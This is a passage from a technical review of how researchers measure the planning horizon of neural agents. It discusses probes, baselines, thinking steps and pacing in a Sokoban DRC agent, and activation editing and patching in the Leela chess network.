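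A probe that sees only one square of the raw board reaches an F1 of 0.96 on the "never" class, compared with 0.99 for a probe on the activations. Most squares belong to this easy class, so it largely determines plain accuracy. The class scores imply that the one-square baseline classifies a little over 90% of squares correctly and the layer 2 probe about 99%. The two differ by 0.68 in macro F1 but by less than 0.1 in accuracy.

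An accuracy threshold can make a horizon meaningless when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict, for each square, whether a box will leave it exactly k steps from now. The answer is yes for at most one square in 64, so a probe that always answers no is at least 98.4% accurate at every distance. With a 90% threshold, its horizon would be as long as the longest episode.

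Macro F1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. "Never" is one of five classes, so a probe that classifies it almost perfectly scores nearly 0.2 even if it identifies no pushes, which is most of the baseline's 0.25. Leaving the class out would lower the one-square probe's score at layer 1 from 0.87 to 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.85, the layer would pass only if "never" is counted.

Bush and colleagues used plain accuracy for their probes of the agent's next ten actions, because no action is as common as the label "never" is among the squares. They add that accuracy was usually higher than macro F1 for these probes too, so using macro F1 would have shifted their curves.

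### How a probe can overestimate or underestimate the horizon

A probe can be accurate because it computes the agent's future moves itself, without decoding a plan. The deep predictors in the previous section got MuZero's next five moves right 40% of the time without access to its plan. A strong enough probe could learn to solve Sokoban levels the way the agent does, and it would then predict distant pushes from activations that encode only the present board. With a fixed threshold, this would make the estimated horizon far too long. If the probe were instead compared with an equally strong observation baseline, the baseline could make the same predictions, so the gap would nearly vanish and the estimate would be far too short.

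Even a linear probe does some of the computation itself when its input is wide. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's value estimate, which is the total reward it expects. A probe on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, but a probe on one square explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. A probe given only the average of each channel over the board scored almost as high as the whole-layer probe. They think the successful probes were probably counting, indirectly, the squares the agent will step on, because each step reduces the total reward and the count nearly determines the value.

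The same shortcut could make the estimated planning horizon too long. A whole-layer probe that counts arrows could predict whether a level will still be unfinished in forty steps, without any information about what the agent will be doing then. One-square probes can't count arrows across the board, which is a good reason to prefer them when the network's layout allows it.

The opposite error arises when the network stores its plan in a form that a weighted sum can't decode. In an invented example, two units each take the value 1 or −1, and the network plans to go left when the values match and right when they differ. A probe with one weighted sum per direction, like the 160-weight probe, can get only two of the four combinations right, because flipping both signs reverses its answer but leaves the plan unchanged. Multiplying the two values gives the right answer every time. A linear probe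 would therefore find no planning horizon in a network that stored every planned step this way.

Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes linear storage and would need non-linear probes if that assumption were too restrictive. The method also assumes that the network's activations line up with the board. They expect this to fail for agents such as those that control simulated robots with plain fully connected networks, where a probe would have to read a whole layer. For chess, Jenner and colleagues used the bilinear probe described earlier, which is non-linear.

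One way to tell the two errors apart is to strengthen the probe in stages and train each version on both the activations and the raw input. If the scores on the activations rise much more than those on the input, the weaker probe was probably missing something the network stores. If the input scores catch up, the probe is probably doing the prediction itself. The layer 2 results fit the second pattern, since moving to a 3×3 patch added 0.01 on the activations and 0.27 on the raw board. Scores near 1 have little room to rise, so this check works best at distances where the probe still makes many mistakes.

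### What to subtract from the curve

An observation baseline may be too weak a comparison. A probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, like the one used for Leela, can be a stronger baseline because even random filters carry information from one square to another.

In a DRC(3,3), the activations at one square depend on distant squares even before training, but the one-square observation baseline uses only the contents of that square. Part of the one-square probe's gap of 0.68 could therefore come from the architecture spreading information around the board rather than from planning. An untrained recurrent network also keeps some trace of earlier boards, which could show which box the agent has been pushing. The current board alone does not show this.

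For a fair comparison, the boards shown to the untrained copy and the labels should both come from the trained agent's games. If the untrained copy played its own games, it would move almost at random and the probe would have a different future to predict. Because the labels depend on how the agent behaves, Bush and colleagues collected new games and trained new probes for each stage of training they examined. The random probes in their steering experiments have random weights but read the trained network, so they aren't an untrained-network baseline.

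Subtracting either baseline usually lowers the near end of the curve most, because the present board already limits what can happen in the next few steps. The horizon, however, depends on the far end. In the invented curve from earlier, the probe still scored 0.21 above the observation baseline at 50 steps, so the horizon was 50 for a required gap of 0.2. Suppose the untrained copy scores 0.58 at 20 steps and 0.52 at 50. The probe then scores 0.22 above it at 20 steps but only 0.14 above it at 50, so the horizon drops to 20.

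The two baselines largely contain the same information, so subtracting both would be a mistake. Subtracting the higher one at each distance is safer. For Leela, subtracting the untrained copy's 15% leaves most of the third ply's 92%, but a similar comparison leaves almost nothing of the seventh ply's score. Taufeeque and colleagues report no observation baseline for their box probe, so the fifty-step figure is only a horizon for a fixed threshold. Neither baseline rules out the possibility that a probe relies on the learned features of the present board described in the previous section.

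### One probe for each distance, or one for all

A separate probe for each distance can be fitted with the best weights for that distance. This helps if the network stores near and distant moves in different channels, as the Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does. A shared probe uses the same weights for every distance, so a channel that helps with distant moves may cause false predictions about near ones. Separate probes will therefore tend to give a longer estimated horizon, provided there is enough data.

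Training a separate probe for each distance makes it easier to mistake general regularities for a plan. A probe trained only on cases forty steps ahead can learn that levels are usually nearly over by then, or that certain squares tend to be in use late in a level. A shared probe is less able to learn such patterns, and if it succeeds at long distances, the network must encode distant moves in much the same way as near ones.

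Training a separate probe for each number of steps ahead leaves few examples per weight. Bush and colleagues trained their one-square probe, which has 160 weights, on about 107,000 steps with 64 squares each, or 6.8 million examples. Their probes for the action k steps ahead read the whole board and had 10,240 weights, with at most one example per step, so they had about ten examples per weight, and fewer as k grows. The matching observation baseline has only 2,240 weights, so overfitting would hurt it less. A shortage of data could therefore explain some of the small gap between these probes and their baseline, though probably not all of it.

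A researcher can check whether the probes had too little training data by retraining them on half of the data. If the scores at long distances drop noticeably, they would probably rise with more data, which would mean the estimated horizon is too short.

### Training on some levels and testing on others

Both Sokoban teams tested their main probes on the same kind of level they had trained them on. If a probe does worse on a different kind of level, the agent may encode less of its future there, or it may encode the same amount in a way that the old weights don't fit. Training a second probe on the new levels can distinguish these explanations, because if that probe does well, the agent still encodes the information.

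Some evidence suggests that a probe's weights also work on other kinds of levels. Bush and colleagues applied their probes to levels with five or six boxes and to levels without the agent on the board, and the decoded arrows still connected boxes to targets. These are selected examples without scores, so they show that the encoding is similar, but not how much accuracy a probe loses.

Taufeeque and colleagues report accuracy only for the next action. They combined next-action probes for every square into one choice of move, fitting the combination on 3,000 levels of mixed difficulty. It was right 83% of the time on those levels and 77.9% of the time on separate medium levels. The combination has only seven adjustable numbers, too few to memorise the training levels, so accuracy probably dropped because the levels were different. A five-point drop when predicting just one step ahead suggests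 that results for a longer horizon could be quite sensitive to the choice of test levels.

Retraining a probe from a different random start matters much less. Across five one-square probes, the standard deviation of every class F1 that Bush and colleagues report is below 0.001. But all five were trained on the same agent's activations, so this doesn't show how much the horizon would vary between agents trained in the same way.

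### What a reported horizon should state

Two published horizons are comparable only if a reader can check that the researchers made the same choices, or can estimate the effect of the differences. A report should therefore give:

- the label, including whether it refers to an exact step or to the next use of a square
- the probe's form, its input and its number of weights, with scores for a smaller and a larger version
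- the layer or layers it read, and whether the researchers chose them without using the test data
- the score, the classes it includes, and the threshold or gap that defines the horizon
- the scores of an observation baseline and an untrained copy of the network at every distance
- whether one probe covered all distances, and how many test cases and episodes there were at the longest one
- the levels used for training and for testing, and how many of them the agent solves
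- the number of agents tested, as well as the number of probes trained on each

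## How level difficulty and computation time change the estimate

The choice of test levels and the amount of computation the agent does before a researcher reads its activations can each change the decodable horizon as much as the choice of probe does. Researchers usually vary the amount of computation by adding thinking steps, on which the agent receives the same board again and computes as usual but can't move. Difficulty and computation time interact because the agent needs the extra computation mostly on hard levels.

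### Unfiltered, medium and hard levels

The "ordinary" levels in earlier sections are the unfiltered set from a public collection by Guez and colleagues. This set comes straight from a level generator and includes some difficult levels. Guez and colleagues sorted the medium set in the same way as the hard set, but with a weaker network.

Unfiltered levels barely separate a strong agent from a weaker one, as the success rates from Taufeeque and colleagues show:

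| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| DRC(3,3) | 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| ResNet | 100 million | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |

After two billion steps, the two networks differ by 1.4 points on unfiltered levels and by 17 on medium ones. A difference in how far ahead they plan could be just as hard to see on unfiltered levels, because both networks solve nearly all of them and most solutions are short.

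The harder sets seem to be hard for ResNets as well as DRC networks, even though DRC networks were used to sort the levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues compared saved versions of their networks, DRCs and ResNets that did equally well on the easier sets mostly did equally well on the hard set.

Harder levels can either lengthen or shorten the decodable horizon. They take more steps, so they contain more distant pushes to test, but the agent also changes or abandons more of its plans, which lowers the probe's score. The net effect is unknown because neither team published one probe's accuracy curve for all three level sets. Bush and colleagues scored their probes on 1,000 unfiltered episodes and used handmade levels for other experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues incorrectly write that those probes were evaluated on "simple toy-levels", which they contrast with their own hard levels.

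### Forced moves and real choices

Long solutions and solutions with many choices both make a level difficult, but they affect a probe differently. In a corridor one square wide, the agent can only push a box forward, so the first push determines the rest. A probe that correctly predicts that a box will go through a ten-square corridor can therefore predict the remaining pushes without decoding any further choices. In an open area, the agent could push the box in several directions from each square, and at each choice the agent may change its plan or the probe may decode the plan incorrectly.

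In an invented example, two levels each need 30 pushes. The corridor level has real choices only at pushes 3 and 6, while the open level has one at every third push, ten in all. A probe decodes each choice correctly 90% of the time, and one error makes all its later predictions wrong. At the thirtieth push, the probe is right with probability 0.9² = 81% in the corridor level and 0.9¹⁰ = 35% in the open one. If the horizon is the furthest push the probe predicts with at least 80% accuracy, it is 30 pushes in the corridor level and 8 in the open level, even though the probe decodes each choice equally well in both.

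An observation baseline that reads a 3×3 patch removes only part of this effect, because the patch shows the corridor walls but not whether a box will ever come through.

A more direct remedy is to plot accuracy against the number of choices instead of the number of steps. At each push, a researcher could try the alternatives, run a solver on the resulting boards, and count a choice only if at least two pushes leave the level solvable. The A\* solver that Taufeeque and colleagues ran took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level, so this would be slow but possible for a small test set.

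Forced routes can still be hard for the network. Taufeeque and colleagues built square zig-zag levels in which the agent must take boxes through a series of vertical lanes to reach the targets. To run the DRC(3,3) on larger boards than it was trained on, they replaced its output stage with small probes. The network solved every zig-zag up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels it pushed boxes through some lanes but never found the whole path. Anyone could trace the route on the map, so a failure to decode distant pushes here would reflect a limit of the network rather than an unpredictable future.

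### Chess puzzles that the network already solves

The hard Sokoban set contains levels that networks like the agent failed, whereas Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network failed.

Keeping only solved puzzles makes a network appear to look ahead more often than it does. Suppose a network works out the third ply in 30% of puzzles, and then finds the right first move 90% of the time. In the other 70%, it relies on general patterns and finds the right move 10% of the time. It solves

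0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

of all puzzles, and it had worked out the third ply in 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, of the ones it solved. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a perfect probe would score 79% on the solved puzzles and 30% on the full set.

Discarding puzzles that the smaller network solves has a similar effect, because it removes positions where a simple pattern is enough. Both filters make sense for showing that Leela looks ahead and finding out how, and are a problem only if someone takes the result as an estimate of how far Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

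Keeping only the puzzles that a network solves also makes networks hard to compare, because a weak network gets an easier set than a strong one and its accuracy curve may look just as good. A fair comparison requires testing both on the same puzzles, including ones they fail. Sandmann and colleagues found an 11-point drop between solved and failed puzzles, which gives a rough idea of how much this filter affects the estimate.

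Because each of the player's turns has only one winning move, it is also clear what the probe should predict. Ordinary positions often have several equally good continuations. If 40% of positions had two equally good third moves and the label picked between them at random, even a probe that decoded Leela's choice perfectly would score only 80%.

Removing ties therefore makes the test of the probe fairer, but it also changes which positions the test covers. The horizons of four to six plies in chess describe forcing lines, in which the opponent has few replies, and could be shorter in quiet positions where several plans are reasonable. Quiet positions could be tested by letting Leela play both sides and using its own later moves as labels, as the Sokoban studies did with their agents' moves.

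### What thinking steps do to the decoded plan

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. At three ticks per step, this added 15 ticks, or 45 layer applications. After each tick, they used one-square probes to decode the planned box pushes and the agent's own path from the last layer, and compared them with what the agent went on to do. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels, and also rose in the other two layers. They published the scores as curves, not in a table.

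Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the length of the plan by following the decoded arrows from each box until the chain broke, then adding up the chain lengths. The total grew over the thinking steps, and the F1 score started low and rose quickly. Some of the growth happened between the three ticks of a single step.

A rising F1 score means the decoded plan is getting closer to what the agent will do, not necessarily that the plan is getting better. The agent acts on the last tick's plan, so that plan would match its behaviour better than an earlier draft even if all the changes in between were arbitrary. Bush and colleagues also trained their probes on activations from the third tick of each step, so the probes may be less accurate on the first two.

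If a plan becomes easier to decode during thinking steps, the reason can't be that less of the episode is left, because nothing on the board moves during those steps. As a further comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan decoded from the ResNet, which has no memory, didn't improve over the steps of an episode.

### Success rates with and without extra time

Success rates are better evidence that the plan itself improves. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%. (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the same figure for ten repeats of the first board.) A breakdown by level shows where the gain comes from:

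| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| Newly failed | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.3% |
| Failed both times | 16.5% |

These shares imply that the agent solved 76.6% of the levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with them. The extra time did not change the return on half of the levels.

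On levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. Levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. Both results suggest that the agent uses thinking steps to consider more distant pushes, and that it plans less far ahead at the first step than it would a few steps later.

The agent's success dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. In a separate collection of levels, many of them larger, it solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it needed 128 steps to solve another. For most groups of levels in that collection, any benefit from thinking steps came within the first two to four.

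An accuracy curve for a DRC agent should therefore come with the number of thinking steps. Neither team broke the improvement in F1 down by distance, so their results don't show how many steps extra thinking adds to the decodable horizon. The network could be adding arrows for distant pushes or correcting arrows for pushes only a few steps away.

### Pacing as self-made thinking time

In normal play, a DRC agent must move at every step, so it cannot wait. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. They found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting in the first five steps of an episode.

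To see what happens to the plan, they compared these cycles with the matched steps described earlier, at which the agent wasn't pacing. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 of 51% at the start of a cycle, against 68% at the matched steps. The gap suggests that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The plan then improved faster than usual:

| Change per step | During a cycle | Outside a cycle |
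|---|---|---|
| F1 of the box probe, hard levels | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| F1 of the box probe, medium levels | +1.40 points | +0.84 points |
| Length of the decoded plan, hard levels | +2.03 squares | +1.37 squares |

The rates are higher for medium levels in both columns, so the network seems to settle its plan faster when the level is easier. This comes closest to a direct comparison of the same probe at two difficulties.

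Pacing only partly makes up for the poor start. At these rates, a ten-step cycle on a hard level would close 3.6 points of the 17-point gap with a matched episode, or about a fifth. Some of the faster improvement may also come from the low starting point, since the researchers matched steps by time, not score, and a plan that scores 51% has more room to improve than one that scores 68%.

Three further experiments give stronger evidence that the agent paces in order to compute. Forcing six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When a cycle of N steps was replaced with N thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. In the third experiment, new agents were trained with the option to do nothing, for a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points. They waited more when the penalty was smaller, but the total number of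 steps they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly the same. A few cycles remained under every condition and may be accidental.

The agent gets three ticks of computation per step, whether it paces or pushes a box. Pacing delays irreversible pushes until the plan is further along. The agent can therefore be at the same step in two levels, after the same amount of computation, with its plans at different stages. Averaging the measured horizon over both levels would hide this difference, so it would make sense to report episodes with early pacing separately.

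### The corridor test: a horizon from behaviour

The corridor level described earlier can be used to measure a planning horizon without a probe. If the agent avoids the push that earns a point but blocks the corridor, it has probably accounted for the box at the far end. Bush and colleagues made versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, reflected and rotated them, and counted how many the agent solved with between zero and five thinking steps. They report 80 levels for each length, although they started from eight levels, which would give only 64 if each had eight orientations.

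| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels | Layer applications before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 9 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 18 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 27 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 36 |

The agent's reach grows by about four squares per thinking step. This rate is approximate because the experiments covered only four lengths and could add only whole steps. If the reach grows at a constant speed, any speed between about 2.7 and 6 squares per step fits the results. (The paper's text once gives the second length as 4, but the levels have 6.)

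An agent could pass this test with a simple rule, such as never pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor, but that rule would work equally well for corridors of any length and wouldn't need extra time for longer ones. The steady increase in time needed as corridors get longer is therefore better evidence of looking ahead than the success rate at any one length.

The test also has weaknesses. An agent that sees the danger may still fail the level for another reason, and requiring it to solve half the levels is as arbitrary as any threshold for a probe. The result can also depend on small details. In a related set of 200 levels with corridors of varying lengths, where the agent starts one square away from the box instead of next to it, the agent solved none without thinking steps but the vast majority with them.

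The reach of two squares on the first move can't be compared directly with box pushes decoded fifty steps ahead, because the two figures come from different agents and measure different things. The agent with the fifty-step result had trained for eight times as many steps. Its figure leaves out the start of each episode and can count several short routes that the agent will use one after another, while the corridor test requires a single unbroken chain of squares before the first move. The corridor test is the more relevant measure for someone worried about an early mistake that can't be undone.

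### How the network extends a route

The weights that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes explain why reach should grow steadily with time. Its plan-extension kernels are 3×3 filters that lengthen a planned route by one square each time the network applies them. They act on channels that each stand for one direction, so activity on a square of a "push right" channel means that a box there will go right. The process runs roughly like this:

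1. Filters on the picture of the board activate a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Forward kernels extend a route in its own direction, so a "push right" square activates the square to its right. Backward kernels activate the square to its left, from which the box would have to come.
3. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so that a route going down can continue to the right. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
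4. Walls and targets add negative activity, which stops the route. At a dead end, the negative activity spreads back along the route and weakens it, which gives an alternative room to grow.

A DRC(3,3) applies a layer nine times per step, so a route could grow by at most nine squares per step from each end. Measured growth is slower. On a 20×20 level, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps, or about two squares per step from each end. The corridor result of four squares per step seems faster, because the path grows back from the far box in the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate. If it grew from both ends, the two speeds would match. Growth may be faster in a corridor because no other route competes, but the two networks also differ in their training, so the comparison is rough.

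The signal also fades after 10 to 15 squares, as it did on the 40×40 level. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25, although no number of thinking steps had got it past 15×15 before. So a horizon can be short because the network hasn't had time to extend the route, or because the signal fades before the route is complete. Extra thinking steps help only with the first problem. The longest corridor in the corridor test was 14 squares, which is already in the range where the signal faded on the 40×40 level, so it would be risky to assume that a 30-square corridor needs only four more thinking steps.

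Computation time also affects which plan a probe finds. In another experiment, the researchers placed two unfinished routes to the same target in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was still two short, it chose the shorter. The network seems to keep whichever route connects first and most strongly, and it usually ends up with short routes only because they take less time to complete. A probe applied after two or three ticks may therefore decode a route that is still competing with another.

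### Dividing the computation between layers and ticks

Besides the nine-layer DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks. Like the DRC(3,3), both apply a layer nine times per step. The researchers found evidence of planning in both, so a DRC can plan with only one layer, or without repeating its computation within a step.

The split between layers and ticks affects how a researcher should measure the growth of a plan. The DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times per step, so a single probe might serve for all nine readings. The DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each, and each layer needs its own probe. Plotting F1 against ticks would make the DRC(9,1) look nine times faster than the DRC(1,9), even if both extended their plans at the same speed per layer application. Plotting F1 against layer applications would avoid this.

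A DRC(1,1) applies its one layer once per step, so it does a ninth as much computation as a DRC(3,3). In the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues, thinking steps still improved its plan and made it less likely to place its first boxes too early. But unlike with the DRC(3,3), the levels it newly solved with more thinking steps didn't have longer solutions. Forced thinking removed about 60% of its cycles, a smaller share than for the DRC(3,3). Its F1 over thinking steps was 60%, against 84% for the DRC(3,3), according to a caption.

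Extra time therefore doesn't make a DRC(1,1) equivalent to a DRC(3,3). One possible reason is that a single layer has 32 channels per square to hold the plan, while three layers have 96. The DRC(1,9) has the same storage as the DRC(1,1) but far more computation per step, so running the corridor test on all four networks would help separate the effect of storage from that of computation per step.

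### When the effect appears in training

All three studies place the start of planning early in training. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the researchers tracked the weights with which directions compete on a square. They compared the average weight from a direction's channel to itself (self) with the average weight to the other directions' channels (cross):

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

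The score is 1 when each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million training steps and reached 1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights kept growing after that, but the pattern didn't change.

Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. For each saved version, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it failed normally but solved with five thinking steps. The versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from thinking steps. The increase in the probes' F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time appeared at a similar stage of training.

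This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost everything about a network improves early in training, and any two improving quantities will correlate. The count of extra levels also leaves out levels that the agent solves without thinking steps but fails with them. For Taufeeque and colleagues' fully trained agent, counting only newly solved levels would have overstated the net gain by nearly half.

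Taufeeque and colleagues measured the net gain from thinking steps, which is the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps, and it grew a little more until 200 million. It then stayed stable on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, while the agent's success on medium levels without thinking steps kept rising. They suggest that the network had learned when to take time on its own. If that is right, a trained agent that gains little from thinking steps may still plan far ahead, because it already takes the time it needs.

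## Whether the agent acts on the distant steps it encodes

A network can encode a distant step without using it to choose its present move. A Sokoban agent might store the route of its last box from the start but use it only once the other three boxes are in place. A probe would decode that route many steps ahead, even if erasing it would have left the agent's first move unchanged. To get from a decodable step to a planning horizon, one has to accept several premises:

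1. A probe predicts the agent's move k steps ahead from its present activations.
2. The network worked out that move, and the probe only reads it.
3. The network uses the encoded move, so changing it changes what the agent does.
4. The network uses it now, to choose the present move, and doesn't just keep it until step k arrives.
5. The present move depends on it because the network takes account of where the line leads, and not because both moves belong to a pattern that the network has learned.

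Probe scores and baselines can support the claim that the network, rather than the probe, computed the decoded steps. Testing the last three premises requires interventions, in which researchers change a network's activations and record what it does next.

### Editing a planned push

Taufeeque and colleagues used the weights of their Sokoban probes to edit the agent's activations. To make the network represent "up" on a square, they made the smallest change to the activations h there that raises the probe's "up" score, p · h, to a chosen level α:

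h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the list of the probe's weights for "up", and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. If the score for "up" is 4 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 26. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing. They also set the scores of the other directions and "never" to zero. A weak edit may have no effect and a very strong one makes the agent act at random, so they tried several values of α for each probe and kept the best.

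They then counted how often the agent's behaviour followed the edit:

| Edited label | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts every edit separately. The best case tries all three directions that the agent would not have taken, and counts a success if any of them works without immediately trapping a box. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent seemed to resist edits that would leave a box stuck against a wall. But three attempts would raise the score even without such resistance. If the attempts were independent, an average of 49.3% would give a best case of 1 − 0.507³ = 87%, and an average of 7.1% would give 20%. The reported best-case scores are close to these values, so they don't show that the agent was avoiding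 traps.

The agent's own path is the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the network seems not to use. The probe for this path had an F1 of 72.3%, yet edits based on it rarely changed anything. The path may be a by-product of the box plan, since the network copies the box routes into the channels for the agent's movement. In levels that Taufeeque and colleagues built by hand, editing the agent's path worked when the agent could reach a single box by two equally good routes. Editing the box direction worked better when there were more ways to solve the level.

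A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes edits to the same network that changed individual channels instead of following a probe's weights. In a test on 10,000 steps, editing the agent-movement channels made the agent take a different action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probe. An encoded path can therefore look nearly irrelevant under one kind of edit and fairly important under another. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between agent and box to their including steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent channels don't matter.

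To test whether the network needs the plan it carries over from earlier steps, the same study set the carried-over values of the 59 channels that represent routes to zero, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on its stored routes. But this test erases near and distant moves together, so the drop could come mostly from losing the next few pushes.

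### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit, which adds the probe's weights for a class k to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The test used handmade levels that the agent can solve by a short route or a long one. In one set of 200 levels, the boxes and targets are all in one region, and the agent can walk there by either route. In another 200, three boxes are next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

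To change this, the researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the first direction of the long route to a single square, until the agent or the box had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of about the same size.

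| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path. At layer 3, they succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors. A spread that large requires at least one set to have sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. An edit can therefore divert the agent without representing "never", perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path makes the network avoid it. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing, because the random vectors almost never worked there.

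The agent's path was much easier to change in these levels than in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments. In the handmade levels, the agent has to walk before it pushes anything, and both routes lead to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to induce arbitrary wrong directions on hard levels, and many of those directions would have been pointless or harmful.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan four steps after an edit. In their examples, the plan now followed the rest of the long route, across squares they had not edited, so the network had built a new continuation around the imposed first move. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout box route for four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, however, the agent switched to a shorter route.

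### What a causal horizon would require

These experiments show that the Sokoban networks act on the routes they encode, but they don't show how far ahead an encoded step can be and still affect the present move. That distance could be called the causal horizon. To measure it, a researcher would edit the encoded move k steps ahead, leave the nearer ones alone, and compare the result with that of a random edit of the same size:

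E(k) = P(present move changes after the edit) − P(present move changes after a random edit)

H_causal = largest k such that E(k) ≥ d

Here d is a margin chosen in advance, as it is for the decodable horizon.

None of the main Sokoban experiments varies the distance k. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box, target or agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* scores its edits on the agent's next action. Bush and colleagues edited squares several steps ahead, but they edited the whole short route at once and reported one success rate for the entire level. An appendix to their paper varies which squares they edited, which probably comes closest to varying k.

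There is one indirect sign that later steps affect what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues found that an edit often failed to make the agent push a box against a wall when the box would later have to come away from the wall to reach its target. They suggest that the activations on other squares still contradicted the edit. If so, the planned later pushes stopped the edit from changing the next push, though they don't report how many steps away those later pushes were.

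Ordinary levels are poorly suited to measuring E(k) because many futures begin with the same move. An agent that takes account of the thirtieth push may still make the same first move after someone changes that push. The corridor levels work better because the right first move depends on a box at the far end. A researcher could give the agent enough thinking steps to work out the far box's route, change that route to "never", and see whether the agent now makes the greedy push. Repeating this with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares would give E(k) at four distances. The researcher would need to hold the edit in place on every tick, because the network could otherwise rebuild the route from neighbouring squares.

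### Patching distant moves in chess

The chess experiments do vary the distance. They also have the advantage that Leela's policy network keeps no memory between positions, so it can't store a future move for later use. If changing the encoded third ply affects the output at all, it affects the choice of the present move.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time with activations from the altered copy of the puzzle, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. Patching the square where the third ply lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares (excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third plies) averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from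 50% to only 37%.

They also traced how the information reaches the first move. One attention weight in L12H12 carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Cruz found that patching the fifth ply's landing square still had an effect in most sets of five-ply puzzles, especially after a sacrifice, while patching the seventh ply's had only a small effect. Attention head L12H12 shows the same decline. It carries information directly from the fifth ply's landing square to the first ply's in sets 11223 and 11234, but from the seventh ply's in only a few sets, and weakly.

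In these results, Leela's causal horizon is two plies in most of the puzzles, four after some sacrifices, and at most six, depending on the required margin. That is close to the decodable horizon for the player's own moves. The two measures differ for the opponent's replies, which a probe can decode but which have little effect when patched.

The causal estimate could be too short or too long for several reasons. If the change to the board doesn't alter the fifth ply, the two sets of activations on its square will be similar, and patching will do little even if the network relies on them. A patch also replaces everything the network encodes about a square, including facts about the present position. In the puzzle that ends with a rook's move to h4, h4 may matter both because lines of attack cross it now and because the rook will land there. If the fifth ply lands on the same square as the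 first or third, as in sets 11231 and 11221, patching can't separate their effects.

### Two candidate moves at once

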